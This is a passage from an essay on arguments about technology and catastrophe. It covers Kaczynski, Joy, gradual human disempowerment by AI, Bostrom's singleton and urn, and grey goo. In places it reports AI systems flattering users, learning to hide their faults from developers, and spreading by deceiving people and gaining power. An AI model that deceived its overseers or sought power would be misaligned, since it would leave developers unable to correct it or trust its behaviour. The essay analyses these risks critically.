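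A firm that trades shares might put computers in its traders' heads. The computer proposes a trade, and the trader takes a second to consider and approve it. A rival firm lets its computers trade without approval and makes a thousand trades in that second. Having the computer in her head doesn't remove the trader's delay, because the delay comes from her own thinking. Unless her judgement is good enough to make up for it, her firm will lose money until it stops requiring her approval too.

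Moravec had given a general version of this argument in a passage that Joy quotes. When a land bridge joined North and South America, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years, because their metabolisms and their reproductive and nervous systems were slightly more effective. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. People with computers implanted in their heads would face the same problem, because they would still need food.

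People might leave biology behind, which would raise the question of whether they were still the same people, but they would still face competition. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes an economy of uploaded humans that runs too fast for anyone else to compete in. Competition fills it mostly with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive individuals. Most people who hoped to keep up by uploading themselves would presumably not be among those few.

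More could reply that the human part need not be fast if its job is to choose the aims. The trader could set limits in the morning on what her computer may buy, and let it trade all day. But then she is delegating again, and her firm will keep to her limits only if its rivals must keep to similar ones. Moravec himself noticed that governments could arrange this, since markets are not completely free. They could tax the robot industries and use the money to support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Such laws would protect people without computers in their heads just as well, so merging does not seem to be the main safeguard. Merging might help people keep up for a time, but it might also give some of them a great advantage over the rest, which probably would not have reassured Kaczynski.

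### The version in AI safety

AI safety researchers have since developed a fuller argument of this kind, in which people gradually lose influence as AI takes over the work and decisions that institutions used to need people for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is named for this process and contrasts it with the more familiar fear of a sudden takeover by a hostile machine.

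Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why economies, governments and cultures serve people even as well as they do. This is partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but they think it matters more that these systems have always needed people. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work too. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. If machines did the work, wages would disappear, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

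Governments also rely on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, so they have reasons to educate them and listen to them. A government that lives mainly on oil revenue needs its citizens less and is often less accountable to them. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government with automated forces would no longer have to worry about that. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, but machines could keep spreading it whatever happened to its followers.

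Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence these systems have on one another can spread harm as easily as correct it. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying to keep the law on its side. Fixing a problem in one system can also move it to another. If the government taxed AI companies and supported everyone who had lost a job, people would rely for support on a government that no longer needed them.

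In the milder outcome, people remain prosperous but have less and less say in what happens. In the harsher one, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, much as Moravec had predicted, and people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich. Kulveit and colleagues think this could plausibly lead to extinction.

This argument closely resembles Kaczynski's. In both, people lose control without the machines rebelling, through steps that seem reasonable at the time and are hard to reverse. Both also describe people whom nobody needs any more. Kaczynski compares them to domestic animals, and Kulveit and colleagues compare them to cattle on an industrial farm. Yet Kulveit and colleagues mention neither Kaczynski nor Joy in their 2025 paper. They do cite Bostrom's 2002 catalogue, which includes the slow erosion of human potential and values by evolutionary development.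 They also cite the production web of Critch and Russell, who trace the fear of machines back to Butler, the computing pioneer Alan Turing and Wiener without mentioning Kaczynski. The later authors may have reached similar conclusions independently or preferred not to cite a murderer.

The newer argument also fills two gaps in Kaczynski's. Kaczynski said that nobody could guess how machines in control would behave, so he gave no reason to expect them to treat people badly. Kulveit and colleagues offer the reason that institutions have treated people well partly because they needed them. They also explain how people might lose the ability to take their work back. If students expect machines to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and the skills may start to disappear before the machines are ready. None of this requires any AI to disobey its makers, so Kulveit and colleagues say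 that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.

They are more hopeful than Kaczynski about reform. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that would represent people's interests at machine speed. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get around a limit the more money it costs them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the scenario as a flowchart in which people lose jobs to AI until they cannot afford to live. Since there is no single culprit or event to prevent, it places much of the remedy late in the process, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

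### Whether people would let it happen

The claim that institutions serve people because they need them is only partly true. Norway has earned enormous revenue from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when the oil arrived. Rich countries also spend a great deal on pensioners, whose work they no longer need. Pensioners vote and have children who work, so they are safer than a whole population without jobs would be. But people who already have rights and are used to exercising them may keep them for some time after the original reasons for those rights have gone.

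Jedlička argues more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they imagine slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people will respond to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it does, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by rushing to withdraw their money. People may therefore organise against AI long before it can replace them. He calls a break in society caused by the mere expectation of superhuman AI a "social singularity".

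This is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that automated surveillance could stop protests before they grew, that companies would use their wealth to influence opinion, and that countries which held back would fall behind those that did not. But most of these obstacles would be greatest late in the process. A general strike would work best while companies still needed workers, which is also when people would have most reason to fear for their jobs. Jedlička is right that a forecast should allow for resistance, but his argument does not show that resistance would succeed or that a violent struggle over AI would leave people better off.

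The dispute would be easier to settle if people knew how much they were already delegating to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision.

Such figures could mislead if companies let their AI compile them, because managers would be in much the same position as the officials who learned about the school program from its own reports. Even accurate figures would show only how much work people had handed over, not whether they could still do it themselves. A company could test this by asking some staff to complete a project without AI every year.

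## The argument that competition rewards recklessness

A company that made its staff complete one project a year without AI would have to pay for the exercise, while a rival that skipped it would save the money. Kaczynski based his 2011 essay on disadvantages of this kind and later expanded it into the second chapter of *Anti-Tech Revolution* (Kaczynski, 2020), first published in 2016. He argues that competitors who ignore the distant future beat those who provide for it, and that the winners will eventually be powerful enough to wreck the conditions that all complex life needs. If the argument is sound, it would apply even in a world that never built intelligent machines.

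He was less sure of it than his tone suggests. He says at the start of the chapter that most of the book is reasonably solid, but that here he is going "out on a limb" and rational people may disagree with him.

### The seven propositions

A self-propagating system can promote its survival and spread by growing larger or more powerful, or by giving rise to new systems that share some of its traits. Kaczynski's examples include organisms, beehives, nations, corporations, churches and schools of thought. Nobody has to intend the result, since bees have no plan to multiply hives. He says that the systems with the traits best suited to surviving and spreading tend to survive and spread best. He admits that this is a tautology, so the argument depends on the seven propositions he adds to it:

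1. Wherever there are enough resources, self-propagating systems arise, and natural selection gives them ever subtler ways of surviving and spreading.
2. In the short term, selection favours systems that pursue immediate advantage with little or no regard for later consequences.
3. Systems that are parts of a larger system come to depend on it and on the particular conditions inside it.
4. Transport and communication limit the size of the region in which a system can operate.
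5. For human groups this is the only consistent limit, and some groups will expand until they come close to it.
6. Now that people can travel quickly and communicate instantly around the world, some groups will span the globe. If machines replaced people, some machine systems would do the same.
7. Most power will then belong to a small number of global systems.

Kaczynski says he cannot prove these propositions but finds them plausible. Some are easy to support. The Plains Indians held larger territories once they had horses, and the Persians built a 1,600-mile road so that relays of riders could carry letters across their empire. His example of dependence is the first land animals. Those that kept their gills in case they had to return to the water were burdened by organs they were not using and lost out to those that didn't, which is why whales, which descend from land animals, drown if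 they cannot reach the surface.

The conclusion draws mainly on three of these claims. A few global powers compete for immediate advantage, and their survival, like that of all other life, depends on the climate, air and oceans staying within limits that have held for hundreds of millions of years. Kaczynski finds it extremely hard to imagine such competitors using modern technology without pushing the earth far outside those limits. The propositions about transport explain why this should happen now, since in the past a people that ruined its land damaged only its own region, and others carried on elsewhere.

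The last step is the weakest, because competitors who ignore distant harm may still not do the kind of harm that kills everything. Kaczynski lists mining waste, radioactive waste, carbon dioxide and genetically altered organisms, but he says nobody knows whether together they will make the atmosphere unfit for complex life. He admits that his prediction of a dead planet is an unproven personal opinion. Yet he treats it as nearly certain that the damage will be about as bad as the extinction of the dinosaurs, or worse, and that few people, if any, will survive. His list does not support that much confidence, because he never estimates how much of anything on it would cause such damage.

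He also makes an argument that does not depend on selection. Engineers who study industrial accidents find that disasters are most likely in complex systems whose parts are so tightly connected that a failure in one place quickly spreads to others. The world economy increasingly fits that description. A breakdown of trade and electricity would be terrible, but it would be far more dangerous to cities than to forests or fish.

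### The forest kingdoms

Kaczynski illustrates his claim about short-term advantage with the example of small rival kingdoms in a forest. A kingdom that clears more land can grow more food, feed more people and raise a larger army. One that spares its trees falls behind, and its neighbours destroy it. Only the reckless kingdoms remain, and once they have exhausted the land, they all collapse.

He gives no figures, but suppose two kingdoms each begin with 1,000 soldiers. The army of the kingdom that clears recklessly grows by 4 percent a year, while the restrained kingdom's army grows by only 1 percent.

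| Year | Reckless kingdom | Restrained kingdom | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1,480 | 1,105 | 1.3 |
| 25 | 2,666 | 1,282 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 7,107 | 1,645 | 4.3 |

If the soil fails in year 60, the restrained kingdom was right to spare its trees. But by year 50 it faces an army more than four times the size of its own, so it probably won't survive to year 60.

This result holds only if conquest comes before collapse, and it might not. The restrained kingdom might lie behind mountains where one defender can hold off five attackers. Its rival would not be five times as strong until year 55, so if the soil failed in year 50, the restrained kingdom would outlast it. Nuclear weapons now give some weak countries similar protection.

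The kingdoms could also sign a treaty. If both grew at 1 percent a year, each would have 1,645 soldiers after 50 years and neither would have reason to fear the other. Either might cheat, but five years of secret clearing would give it an army only 16 percent larger, and cleared forest is hard to hide. The other kingdom could start clearing its own long before it was in danger. A treaty is much harder to keep when cheating is easy to hide or brings a sudden, decisive advantage.

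The damage might instead arrive early. If erosion begins in year 20 and the reckless army shrinks by 2 percent a year from then on, its lead never exceeds 1.8 to 1, and the restrained kingdom overtakes it around year 40.

Kaczynski admits that clean historical examples are hard to find. He thinks competition of this kind probably contributed to the collapse of the Maya, but he doesn't think it was the only cause. In several of his other examples, reckless competitors succeed without suffering the ruin he predicts. American miners exhausted the Comstock Lode, a rich body of ore in Nevada, within twenty years, though a similar one in Europe might have supported miners for centuries. The United States nevertheless became the world's dominant economic power.

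The mortgage crisis of 2008 fits the argument better. Kaczynski suggests that many small lenders could not have survived if they had refused to make risky loans while their competitors made them. Many that made them went bankrupt when house prices fell. But the crisis also shows that cautious competitors can gain when recklessness does its damage early. The damage came within a few years, soon enough for some of the more cautious banks to buy their failing rivals cheaply.

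### One victor, an agreement, or a body

Kaczynski doubts that dangerous competition would end if one global power defeated all the others or a few agreed to stop. The leading powers have not managed to abolish war or nuclear weapons. Even if they did make peace, he thinks it would be unstable, because the world would still be complex and tightly connected. Factions within the ruling power would turn on one another once no outside enemy held them together. New groups would also keep arising and finding ways to evade control, as drug cartels, corporations and ambitious armies do now.

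He offers some historical support for the claim about factions. Britain and the United States quarrelled more bitterly in 1944, once Germany was clearly losing, and the American states set up tariffs against one another after winning independence. But factions can compete hard for a long time without destroying what they share. The Allies stayed allied until they had won, and the states soon adopted a constitution that ended the tariffs, although no invader was forcing them to. Their union broke down disastrously in 1861, but it has otherwise lasted for more than two centuries.

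Kaczynski acknowledges one clear success, the agreement among governments to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer. He explains that these chemicals mattered little to the economy and that manufacturers could find substitutes. This is a fair explanation, but in giving it he concedes that competitors can restrain themselves when they lose little by doing so. Each case therefore depends on how much they would lose, and that can change. Solar panels are far cheaper now than when he wrote his essay, though he would reply that people will use the extra energy and demand more.

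Kaczynski's most interesting answer is to the objection that the world could be organised as well as a mammal's body. The body contains huge numbers of cells, which are themselves self-propagating systems, yet they do not compete destructively unless the animal gets cancer. Kaczynski replies that natural selection needed hundreds of millions of years to produce such a body. In each generation it acted on millions of animals, and a lineage had to succeed over short, medium and long periods to survive until now. There will be only dozens or perhaps hundreds of global powers, and the failure of any one of them could disrupt the whole world, so selection would have too few trials to produce a peaceful arrangement.

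### Whether this is natural selection

Kaczynski's reply about the mammal also weakens his own case, because if there are too few global powers for selection to make them cooperate, there may be too few for it to make them reliably ruthless. In an appendix to the book, he uses the same point to explain why governments are less efficient than private firms. He says there are only about two hundred countries, and they rarely form or disappear, so selection has little to act on. But if selection can't make governments efficient, it is unlikely to have removed their foresight.

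He could answer that the forest kingdoms needed no long evolution, because a single round of conquest was enough to remove the prudent ones. That is true, and such crude selection can happen among a handful of competitors. But with so few, luck matters a great deal. A gambler who plays a slightly unfavourable game ten thousand times will almost certainly lose, while one who plays it six times may well come out ahead. Likewise, if a dozen powers compete once, a prudent one may win by luck.

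Countries can also change without being eliminated. Kaczynski cites the Soviet Union and its allies, which failed to keep up with the West and then remodelled their governments and economies on Western ones. He calls this selection, but it was largely imitation. People who can imitate success can also learn from someone else's disaster, which a species cannot do. Kaczynski replies that foresight is a handicap whenever acting on it requires a sacrifice now. Sometimes it is, but leaders also lose power by being caught unprepared. Unless restraint usually does a competitor more harm than good within the period that matters to it, his second proposition is only a warning about what may happen.

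The Cold War is a serious problem for his argument. Two global powers with enough weapons to ruin the earth competed for more than forty years, and neither used those weapons against the other. There were frightening near misses, and forty years is a short time. But both sides accepted limits on their arsenals because they feared the long-term result, which he says such competitors will not do.

### The dispute with Kurzweil over alien civilisations

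Kaczynski found support for his theory in the Fermi paradox. Technological civilisations should have arisen on many planets, yet astronomers have never detected a radio signal from one. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil considered whether civilisations destroy themselves soon after they discover radio. He found it believable that a few had done so, but not that every one of a large number had.

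Kaczynski replied that Kurzweil would be right if self-destruction were a matter of chance, but that if competition drives every technological civilisation to destroy itself, it is not strange that we hear from none of them.

Both have a point. If each of a thousand civilisations independently had a 99 percent chance of destroying itself, the chance that none survived would be about one in 23,000. So Kaczynski needs a process that is common to all civilisations and almost perfectly lethal. If it spared just one in a thousand, there would be one survivor on average, with perhaps millions of years to send signals we could detect.

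Kaczynski's theory does have one advantage over the idea that machines wipe out their makers. That idea doesn't explain why we detect no other civilizations, because the surviving machines could still send radio signals or spread to other stars. Kaczynski expects the machines to die too, because they would compete as their makers did and depend on the same world.

But we would also expect silence if civilisations were very rare, since there would be few to hear from. Kurzweil mentioned an estimate of billions of civilisations but doubted it, and Kaczynski himself thought it wildly overoptimistic.

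### Robots, marsupials and immortality

Moravec applied the same reasoning to robots when he compared people with the marsupials of South America, in a passage Joy quoted. In Kaczynski's argument the competitors ruin the world for everyone, but Moravec predicted that the robots would flourish and only the people they outbid would die out.

Moravec simplified the biology. Many of South America's native mammals, including the giant sloths and the hoofed grazers, were not marsupials. The exchange of species between the continents took far longer than a few thousand years. Opossums survived it and spread as far north as Canada. So superior competitors do not always eliminate the animals they meet, especially when those animals can live on something the newcomers don't want. This may not comfort people much, since robots would want energy and land, which people also need.

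Besides taxes on the robot industries, Moravec had laws in mind. According to Joy, he expected humanity's main job in this century to be keeping those industries cooperative by passing laws that required them to be "nice". But governments compete too. Suppose two countries have robot industries that can grow by 10 percent a year, and one country taxes them to keep its citizens in comfort, which slows their growth to 8 percent. After 50 years the other country's industries are two and a half times as large. Like the kingdom that spared its trees, the country with the tax would then need strong defences or an agreement with its rival.

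In *Anti-Tech Revolution*, Kaczynski turns this reasoning against the transhumanists who hope to live for ever. He doubts that anyone will ever upload a mind accurately, but grants for the sake of argument that uploading, preserving the body and merging with machines will all be possible. He asks who would keep these people running. Firms and governments look after the old and disabled now, he says, partly because they still need most people's work, and workers would bitterly resent a system that they expected to discard them in old age. Once nobody was useful, this reason would disappear. Kaczynski's argument supplied the explanation missing from his manifesto, and Kulveit and colleagues later gave a similar one.

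Merging with machines would not help for long, in his view. A hybrid would keep its biological parts only while they were useful enough to justify the resources they used, and its compassion, sense of beauty and desire for freedom would be among the first things it lost. Uploaded minds would have to change in the same way until they had nothing in common with human ones. The argument assumes that competition will be fierce enough to eliminate every inefficiency. It rarely is, since companies still spend money on gardens and office parties. But the argument is a much better objection to Kurzweil than the complaint that his machines are impossible.

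### Bostrom's answer, and what it would cost

Bostrom (2004) had already described such a future in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He imagines uploaded people who hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, then to put their thoughts into words, and finally to make their personal decisions. Those who prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually there may be a rich and brilliant society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers are conscious, but competition has removed love, humour and play, leaving only drudgery.

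He does not predict that either will happen, but he disputes the comfortable belief that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will keep improving things. Even if life had died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before intelligence evolved, every intelligent observer would be living on one of the exceptions. Humanity's past success is therefore poor evidence that success is normal. The lack of any sign of other civilisations is also poor evidence that they usually fail.

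Bostrom also explains why competition feels gentler now than it may later. Incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. Populations grow slowly because people want fewer children than they could support, and children take many years to grow up. An uploaded mind could copy itself almost at once, so the population of uploads might double in days. No economy could keep pace, and average income would fall until most minds could barely afford to exist.

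Bostrom considers preventing ruthlessly efficient minds from ever arising, but thinks this would fail or would require a society in which nothing was allowed to change. He prefers to change the incentives. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise people who kept their human capacities, so that a worthwhile life was no longer a competitive handicap. But a country that did this alone would fall behind countries that cared only about output. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a moral code that nearly everyone shared and enforced, and it could leave people alone in most matters.

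Bostrom, a transhumanist, shares much of Kaczynski's fear of competition, but he wants to bring it under control, whereas Kaczynski wants industrial society to collapse before it does more harm. Kaczynski would say that a singleton would split into factions like any other victor. Bostrom's possible answer is that advanced minds might be able to inspect one another and commit permanently to an alliance, and that better surveillance and lie detection could make an alliance easier to form.

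The same tools could also keep a cruel government in power forever. Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton might increase the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Past tyrannies have ended because foreign armies defeated them, their subjects rebelled, or a successor changed course. A singleton has no foreign rivals, and if it could read its subjects' minds and fix its rulers' loyalties, neither rebellion nor reform would threaten it. Whatever made it stable enough to overcome Kaczynski's objection would also make its mistakes very hard to correct. If Kaczynski is right that no world regime can last, Bostrom's remedy fails, but permanent tyranny is also impossible.

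A narrower agreement would be safer. The countries that gave up chlorofluorocarbons kept competing in almost everything else. If only a few kinds of competition are deadly, the world may need common rules just for those.

### Alexander and Hendrycks

*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, is the best-known popular account of the problem. It describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they all value. Suppose all the bakers in a town close on Sundays. If one starts opening and takes the others' customers, they open too. People buy about as much bread as before, but the bakers have all lost their day off.

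A law can rescue the bakers, because they compete only with one another. Alexander considers a strong central authority as a general remedy but doubts that a society restrained this way could compete with unrestrained foreign ones. He hopes instead for a "Gardener", something powerful enough to overrule competition on behalf of human values. The Gardener is in effect a benevolent singleton and carries the risk Bostrom noticed.

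Nintil's blog post *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish. If they were only 95 percent selfish, it argues, kindness could win. A little generosity can indeed do a lot if people use it to make rules and shun those who break them. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political economist Elinor Ostrom described how the Swiss village of Törbel had regulated its shared mountain pasture since 1517. No villager could graze more cows there in summer than he could feed through the winter. The villagers could enforce this rule without a world government or much kindness because everyone could see the cows. But they lived side by side for generations and did not fear that a neighbour with more cattle would conquer them. Generosity is less useful to a country that expects a generous policy to make it lose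 a war.

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied the argument to AI systems themselves in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Selection needs variation, a way to pass on traits, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. Companies build many versions, develop new ones from the most successful, and discard the rest. Hendrycks expects competition to push companies and armies towards systems that act with less and less supervision, and he thinks systems good at deceiving people and gaining power may spread best. He recommends designing AI systems' motives carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

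This version avoids the main objection to Kaczynski's argument, because there may be only dozens of global powers, but there can be millions of copies of AI programs, with a new generation every few months.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that the development of AI is more like the domestication of animals. Breeders domesticated wolves by keeping the tame ones, and a company that wants obedient software can select for obedience in the same way. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems would be very dangerous if they began to reproduce without human supervision.

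Their comparison is a good one, but breeders don't always get what they want. People who liked flat-faced dogs produced pugs that struggle to breathe. In April 2025 OpenAI updated one of its models partly based on users' approval, and the new version flattered people so absurdly that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI could correct this mistake because the flattery was easy to see. A system that had learned to hide its faults would be much harder to weed out, because its developers would think it was well behaved.

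### Anthropic's dropped pledge

The behaviour of AI companies is one test of the claim that competitors cannot risk restraint. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy to drop that promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

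This is good evidence for part of Kaczynski's argument. Safety had been one of the company's main reasons for existing, yet it decided not to commit to stopping while others went on. No rival had to put it out of business first. Bostrom had pointed out that those who expect to lose by showing restraint may abandon it before they have lost anything. Competition can then change behaviour much faster than selection could.

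This doesn't show that restraint is impossible, and some AI companies did pause parts of their work later in 2026. Anthropic had also dropped a promise about its future conduct, which gives up less than abandoning safeguards already in place. The exception it kept matters because a company with a large lead can stop for a while without being overtaken, just as a kingdom that began with five times its neighbour's army could spare its trees for 55 years before the neighbour caught up.

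## The argument that small groups could cause mass destruction

Joy was more afraid of individuals than of the states and large companies that are most of the reckless competitors in Kaczynski's argument. Thinking about Kaczynski reminded him of Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and takes revenge by releasing a contagious disease. Joy remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people, but Joy feared that someone just as angry, with different training and the technology of the new century, could kill millions.

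### Joy's argument

Joy doesn't set his reasoning out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics can copy themselves, so a small release can become an enormous one.
2. Making them takes knowledge, but no rare raw materials or large facilities.
3. Companies develop these technologies for profit, so the knowledge and the tools will spread widely.
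4. Among the many people who then have the means, a few will want to use them to kill.
5. Individuals and small groups will therefore gain a power to destroy that only states have had.

He calls the result knowledge-enabled mass destruction. He hardly argues for the fourth step, perhaps because he thought Kaczynski had proved it.

A government that wanted a nuclear weapon needed closely guarded secrets as well as uranium or plutonium, which are hard to obtain and refine. Other governments could detect its tests by their radioactivity. Even biological and chemical weapons tended to require large programmes. Joy says that ideas, by contrast, need no mining or refining, and anyone can copy them. He also thought there might be little warning. The last step in building the atomic bomb was large and hard, but a breakthrough to technology that copies itself uncontrollably could come as suddenly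 as the first cloning of a mammal.

The second step is the most doubtful, because "knowledge" can mean either written instructions or the skill to carry them out, which takes practice. If instructions are enough to make a plague, Joy is right that nobody can contain the danger. But if making one also takes skill, a would-be killer needs time, equipment and many failed attempts, and may well give up or attract attention first.

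### The odds Joy quotes

To support his alarm, Joy cites Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction is at least 30 percent and Kurzweil's that we have a better than even chance of survival, but he doesn't give a period for either. Leslie was thinking of the next five centuries, which makes his figure less startling. A constant risk that added up to 30 percent over 500 years would be about 0.07 percent a year.

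Leslie reached his figure by surveying the known dangers and judging how serious they were. He was also influenced by the physicist Brandon Carter's "doomsday argument", which holds that we should be reluctant to believe that we are exceptionally early among all the humans who will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that humanity will end after either 200 billion births or 200 trillion. Someone who has looked at the dangers gives the early end a 1 percent chance. If she then regards herself as a random pick from everyone who will ever live, being born around 100-billionth is a thousand times more likely with the early end than with the late one. This raises her estimate from 1 percent to about 91 percent.

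Many philosophers reject this reasoning. One reply is that she was also a thousand times more likely to exist if there are a thousand times as many people, which cancels the effect exactly. As Leslie himself says in a passage Joy quotes, the argument can only revise an estimate that somebody already has. Both figures are therefore personal judgements. They are good evidence that two well-informed people were worried, but they don't reliably show how large the risk is.

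### Sixty-nine billion copies in ten hours

Joy's five steps lead to mass death but fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed nine people in ten would still leave about 800 million survivors. To argue that the species could end, Joy needs a weapon that nobody can escape, which is why self-copying machines matter so much to him.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagines a replicator that takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes, to build a copy of itself. The two machines then build two more, and so on. In ten hours, the number of replicators doubles 36 times.

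| Time | Doublings | Replicators |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours 47 minutes | 10 | 1,024 |
| 5 hours 33 minutes | 20 | about 1 million |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 30 | about 1.1 billion |
| 10 hours | 36 | about 69 billion |

Growth like this is very hard to fight once it is under way. If defenders destroyed 999 of every 1,000 replicators, the rest would make up the loss in less than three hours.

Some common bacteria can double about every 20 minutes, almost as fast as Drexler's machine, but they have not covered the earth because they run out of food, poison themselves with their own waste, or get eaten. Drexler knew this, and the replicators in his example use up their supply of chemicals. The arithmetic of doubling shows how little time people might have to respond, but how far a replicator would spread depends on what materials it can use and what obstacles it meets.

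### What became of grey goo

In April 2000, the month of Joy's essay, a nanotechnology researcher tried to work out those limits. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000), which the Foresight Institute put on its website, examines how fast machines could eat the living world. Freitas lists several obstacles, including how fast the machines could travel, whether they could find enough of the chemical elements they needed, how well living things would resist, and how much heat the process would produce. He assumes that turning a kilogram of living matter into machines takes about 100 million joules, which is then released as heat. If the machines spread slowly enough to warm the earth by only about 4°C, they would need about 20 months to finish. Freitas considered that amount of warming close to the limit of what climatologists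 would notice at once.

A rough calculation shows why. All the living matter on earth has a dry weight of very roughly a thousand trillion kilograms, so converting it to goo would release about 10²³ joules. Over 20 months, that is nearly 4 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, about as much extra heating as a doubling of carbon dioxide. If the conversion took a week, the heating would be almost 90 times as strong and would exceed what the earth absorbs from the sun. Drexler had warned, in a passage Joy quotes, that replicators could reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days, but replicators working that fast would be very unlikely to go unnoticed.

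Detecting gray goo would not necessarily stop it. In *Freitas on Gray Goo*, posted to the extropians' email list, Finney (2000) thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but had several concerns. In a post the next day, he considered a defence that would regularly inspect every complex cell on the planet. He doubted that anyone could build it in time, since goo could have "wiped out the world ten times over" first. Another member replied that existing sensors could find very small hot spots.

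Peter McCluskey found a more serious gap. Freitas had calculated the energy that goo would need to convert living things into more goo, but killing them might take much less. A machine that consumed only part of each victim and moved on could spread destruction perhaps ten times as fast for the same heat. McCluskey also doubted that detection was the hard part, since AIDS and wildfires do harm even though people can detect them. Both objections seem right. Freitas showed that grey goo could not be both very fast and very hard to see, which is useful to know but doesn't make it harmless. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey he later wrote with Ralph Merkle, repeats his conclusion that countermeasures are feasible but need a significant effort.

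In 2004 Drexler revised the idea. He and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing does not need machines that roam and copy themselves. A fixed factory full of tiny machines could make products, including the parts of other factories, from chemicals that its owner supplied. It could not move, live off natural materials or evolve. David Darling's encyclopaedia entry *gray goo* describes such a factory as perhaps small enough to fit on a table-top, and inert once unplugged. Phoenix and Drexler thought that a dangerous free-living replicator would be very difficult to build and of little benefit to its maker, but that governments should forbid it anyway. They worried more about ordinary weapons that such factories could make in huge numbers.

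This removes most of the danger of an accident, such as the simple laboratory mistake that Joy wrote could produce grey goo. It does less to prevent malicious use, because someone who wants to destroy the world does not need a commercial reason. However, that person would have to solve an extremely hard engineering problem that nobody else was working on, because companies would not do the hard part for them, as they do in Joy's third step.

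Joy also expected the breakthrough to assemblers "within the next 20 years", or by 2020. Physicists can now place single atoms with the tip of a microscope, and chemists can fold DNA into boxes and moving arms, but nobody has publicly shown a machine that builds whatever its user wants molecule by molecule, let alone one that copies itself. Joy may have been wrong only about the timing, but a lone fanatic is no closer to having the nanotechnology he described than when he wrote. Biology is different because organisms that copy themselves already exist.

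### A million people with one chance in a million

Joy's last two steps depend on numbers. Suppose that a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster this year. If their chances are independent, the probability that none of them causes one is 0.999999 multiplied by itself a million times, or about 37 percent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore about 63 percent, and over five such years, more than 99 percent.

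Independence means that knowing how one person fared tells us nothing about the others, which is seldom quite true. Suppose they all use the same method, which has an even chance of working, and each has a two-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster if it does. Each person's overall chance is still one in a million, but the chance of at least one disaster falls to about 43 percent. If all million were bound to succeed or fail together, it would fall to one in a million.

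The average number of disasters is one in every version. Assuming independence therefore overstates the chance of at least one disaster and understates the chance of many at once. Attacks may not be independent, because murderers often copy one another and a published method that worked once would probably work again.

The result also depends heavily on each person's chance of causing a disaster, which nobody can measure. If that chance were one in a hundred million, the chance of a disaster in any year would be only about 1 percent. The calculation therefore can't establish the actual risk, but it does show that a very rare act can become likely when very many people are able to commit it, even if the risk from each person seems negligible.

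### Bostrom's urn

Nineteen years after Joy's essay, Bostrom turned this reasoning into a general theory in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck and notes that a ball cannot be put back once drawn.

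He illustrates this luck with a story about Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to make, but he imagines that it had required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government might have closed every physics department, but idle students would have tried to guess the reason. The secret would eventually have come out, and people would have begun to destroy cities.

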